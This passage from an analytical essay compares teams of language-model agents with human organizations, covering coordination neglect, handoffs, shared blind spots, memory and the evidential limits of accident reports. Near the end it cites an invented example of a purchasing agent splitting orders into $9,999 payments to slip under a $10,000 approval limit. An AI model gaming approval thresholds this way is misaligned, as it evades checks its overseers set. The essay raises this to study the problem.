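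*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that human organizational principles help agents. Its teams are organized around Thompson's distinction between pooled and sequential work. One kind of manager agent assigns jobs that can be done at the same time, such as searching different areas. Another divides a mission into phases and starts each phase only when the previous one is complete, so that drones find a fire before helicopters carry firefighters to it. Managers can supervise other managers, which lets a large team combine both kinds of work.

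Across 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 agents and eight language models, teams that people had organized on these principles scored 64% higher on average than four existing systems, and teams that a language model had organized scored 44% higher. The existing systems probably differed in more than their structure, and Ji and colleagues designed many of the missions to require heavy coordination. Ji and colleagues also provided no separate kind of manager for reciprocal work, which Thompson thought needed the most communication.

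The gain is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show that agents need organizing for the same psychological reasons as people. A computer scientist would also run independent jobs in parallel and dependent ones in order.

### Do designers neglect coordination?

*Coordination neglect* (Heath and Staudenmayer, 2000) argued that organizations often fail because people hold mistaken everyday beliefs about organizing. People concentrate on dividing a task and perfecting its parts, and think too little about putting the parts back together. They also communicate too little, because someone who knows a fact finds it hard to imagine not knowing it (the curse of knowledge). Specialists also struggle to explain themselves to specialists in other fields.

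Some agent teams fit this description. ChatDev's designers gave every role a detailed job description but let only the agreed solution pass from one phase to the next. HuggingGPT, in which one model assigns jobs to specialist models, doesn't revise the division of work during a run, according to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026). Cursor's equal agents each made small changes, and none took charge of making a whole feature work.

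But the apparent neglect of integration may have been a deliberate compromise. ChatDev's designers had to work around short contexts, and Cursor had tried and dropped an agent for combining the workers' changes. MetaGPT's designers clearly considered integration, since they prescribed the documents that pass between roles. To show that designers have a bias toward underestimating how hard it will be to combine the parts, researchers would have to watch them at work.

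Copying human organizations might lead even careful designers to neglect the work of fitting parts together. Job titles and procedures are written down and easy to copy, but much of this work happens in casual talk in corridors and over lunch, which MetaGPT's designers wanted to exclude.

The evidence is stronger for agents than for their designers. The *CooperBench* pairs often agreed on which lines each agent would edit but neglected how the finished code should behave. This closely resembles what Heath and Staudenmayer described. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave pairs of agents problems that one agent could have solved alone, but showed each agent only part of the problem. The pairs did worse than the single agent, and in some cases agents did not ask their partners for facts they lacked. The paper reports that a simple fix helped and argues that such a simple fix could not have repaired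 poor reasoning.

The Gradient Institute gives an invented example of specialists misunderstanding each other. An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. An agent writing public announcements interprets this as "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. Two agents running on the same model can both interpret the word either way, so this failure may be easier to prevent than between an engineer and a press officer. The announcing agent would still need a reason to check which meaning applied.

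### What agents have and lack

Some differences between agents and people make teamwork easier, and others make it harder. A few do both.

Unlike employees, agents can be copies of one another, because a developer can run a hundred of them on one model. Copies share blind spots, so they are more likely to miss each other's errors and to start with a majority that is wrong. They may be less likely to misread each other's wording, which would help at handoffs. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that using one model throughout an organization can look prudent because it simplifies testing and control, but it exposes every department to the same flaw.

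Agents can also share complete records more easily than people can. A developer can copy a long conversation into another agent's context in moments, whereas the night shift at Piper Alpha could not have absorbed everything the day shift had seen. Sharing the full record makes omissions less likely, but an agent given too much text is more likely to overlook the important part. An agent checking another's work also loses some independence if it reads the other's reasoning.

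Agents don't tire, so they should be less prone to the lapses of a long shift, such as those at Texas City. But their performance can fall as their contexts fill up, and late in a long run they may be more likely to lose information, forget instructions or drift from their roles. The remedy is a fresh context with the right facts in it, rather than the sleep a tired person needs.

Without careers or real rank, agents should be less likely than people to stay silent for fear of a superior. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) lists other reasons human groups fail to share what they know, including limited time, leaving the effort to others and settling early on a favorite option. Agents can also settle early, and they defer even to equals, so they can reach consensus prematurely even without rank. Careers also give people reputations, which help colleagues judge whose warnings to take seriously.

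Without lasting memory, an agent can't learn from last week's bad handoff or discover which colleague tends to skip tests. Many crews in the NTSB's accident study were on their first day together. An agent team with no memory between runs is always as new to each other as those crews, which makes lost information and role confusion more likely. But such a team also can't gradually slip into unsafe habits, as the Black Hawks' controllers and NASA did. If a developer saves agents' notes for later runs, the team can both learn and develop bad habits.

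Agents may also lack tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding that people gain by doing a job. An experienced buyer might know that no customer has ever ordered 105,000 units. An agent without that experience is more likely to approve an order that large, unless someone gives it past sales figures and a reason to consult them.

An agent has no personal stake in the result, so it could be more likely to check work carelessly. A pilot who misses an error may die, and an engineer may lose a license. Making one agent responsible also helps less than making one person responsible, because the agent can be told its duty but can't be held to account afterwards. Yet people with a stake sometimes hide mistakes, or yield to an important customer as the Rogers Commission believed Thiokol's managers had.

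Agents can still have conflicting goals. In another of the Gradient Institute's invented examples, a purchasing agent splits large orders into payments of $9,999 to avoid an approval limit of $10,000, much as a human manager might. Xian and colleagues note that contracts and rewards shape incentives in a firm, while developers set an agent's incentives through training and system design. To discourage such behavior, a company would therefore have to change the agent's training, target or permissions rather than rely on the threat of dismissal.

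### Rare disasters and everyday failures

Accident reports describe rare disasters in organizations that usually succeed, whereas catalogues of agent failures mostly describe common failures on benchmark tasks, which rarely harm anyone. Cemri and colleagues' programming tasks, such as writing tic-tac-toe, even have many solutions published online. The two samples differ so much that several comparisons between agent teams and human organizations are invalid.

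The failure rates of agent teams and human organizations can't be compared directly from these cases. ChatDev failed on most of its tasks and the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded once, but an inquiry into one explosion leaves out the thousands of shifts that ended safely and the small mistakes made during them. The two cases therefore don't show that agent teams are less reliable than oil companies.

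Accident reports also can't show how much a particular weakness raises the risk. Suppose 90% of accidents followed a vague handover. If 90% of uneventful shifts also began with one, the odds of an accident would be the same after a vague handover as after a clear one. If only 10% did, the odds would be 81 times as high after a vague handover. An investigator needs records of uneventful shifts to tell these cases apart.

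A longer list of causes does not mean that human disasters have deeper organizational roots, because an organization with more safeguards has more failures to list when an accident happens. Imagine a plant where a hazard arises every day and four independent safeguards each fail one day in ten. All four fail together about once in 10,000 days, so every accident report lists four failures. An agent team with one equally reliable safeguard would fail one time in ten, and its trace would show only one failure.

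Resemblances between individual cases are weak evidence too. There are thousands of accident reports, so anyone looking for a disaster to match a particular agent failure will probably find one. Hindsight then makes the match look closer by drawing attention to the details the two cases share.

Studies of ordinary work would provide better evidence. The I-PASS researchers counted errors across thousands of hospital admissions, and Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give thousands of doses, most of which presumably did no harm. Airlines place trained observers in cockpits on normal flights to record errors, including those that crews catch. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, but these reports are voluntary, so they are more useful for identifying hazards than for measuring how common they are.

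In an agent team, a near miss might be a wrong total that a tester catches before delivery. Researchers could count such near misses from complete traces without relying on anyone to report them. The "team of rivals" came close to providing this data, but the company could not tell how many of the rejections by the team's critics were justified.

Records from deployed teams are harder to get. Cemri and colleagues found that Manus, a commercial agent system, succeeded on 60% of their simple programming tasks, but they could not label its failures because they had no access to full traces. The Gradient Institute wrote in July 2025 that public reports of real failures were scarce, partly because companies feared for their reputations. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face has since provided a detailed account of one incident, but investigators studied it because it was serious,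 so the account has the same limits as a report on a plane crash.

Li and colleagues avoided much of this mismatch on three of their tasks by giving them to both people and agents. Their full set of 65 tasks is less representative of ordinary work. A model wrote 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own share. That selection is useful for studying how groups pool information, but because of it, the teams' low success rate does not estimate how well they would do in an office.

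A closer comparison would follow human and agent teams through the same ordinary job and count the errors made at each handoff, caught later, and delivered to the customer. If both made ten errors per hundred handoffs, but people caught nine and agents caught five, the agents would deliver five times as many errors. A developer would then do better to improve the agents' checking than their handoffs.
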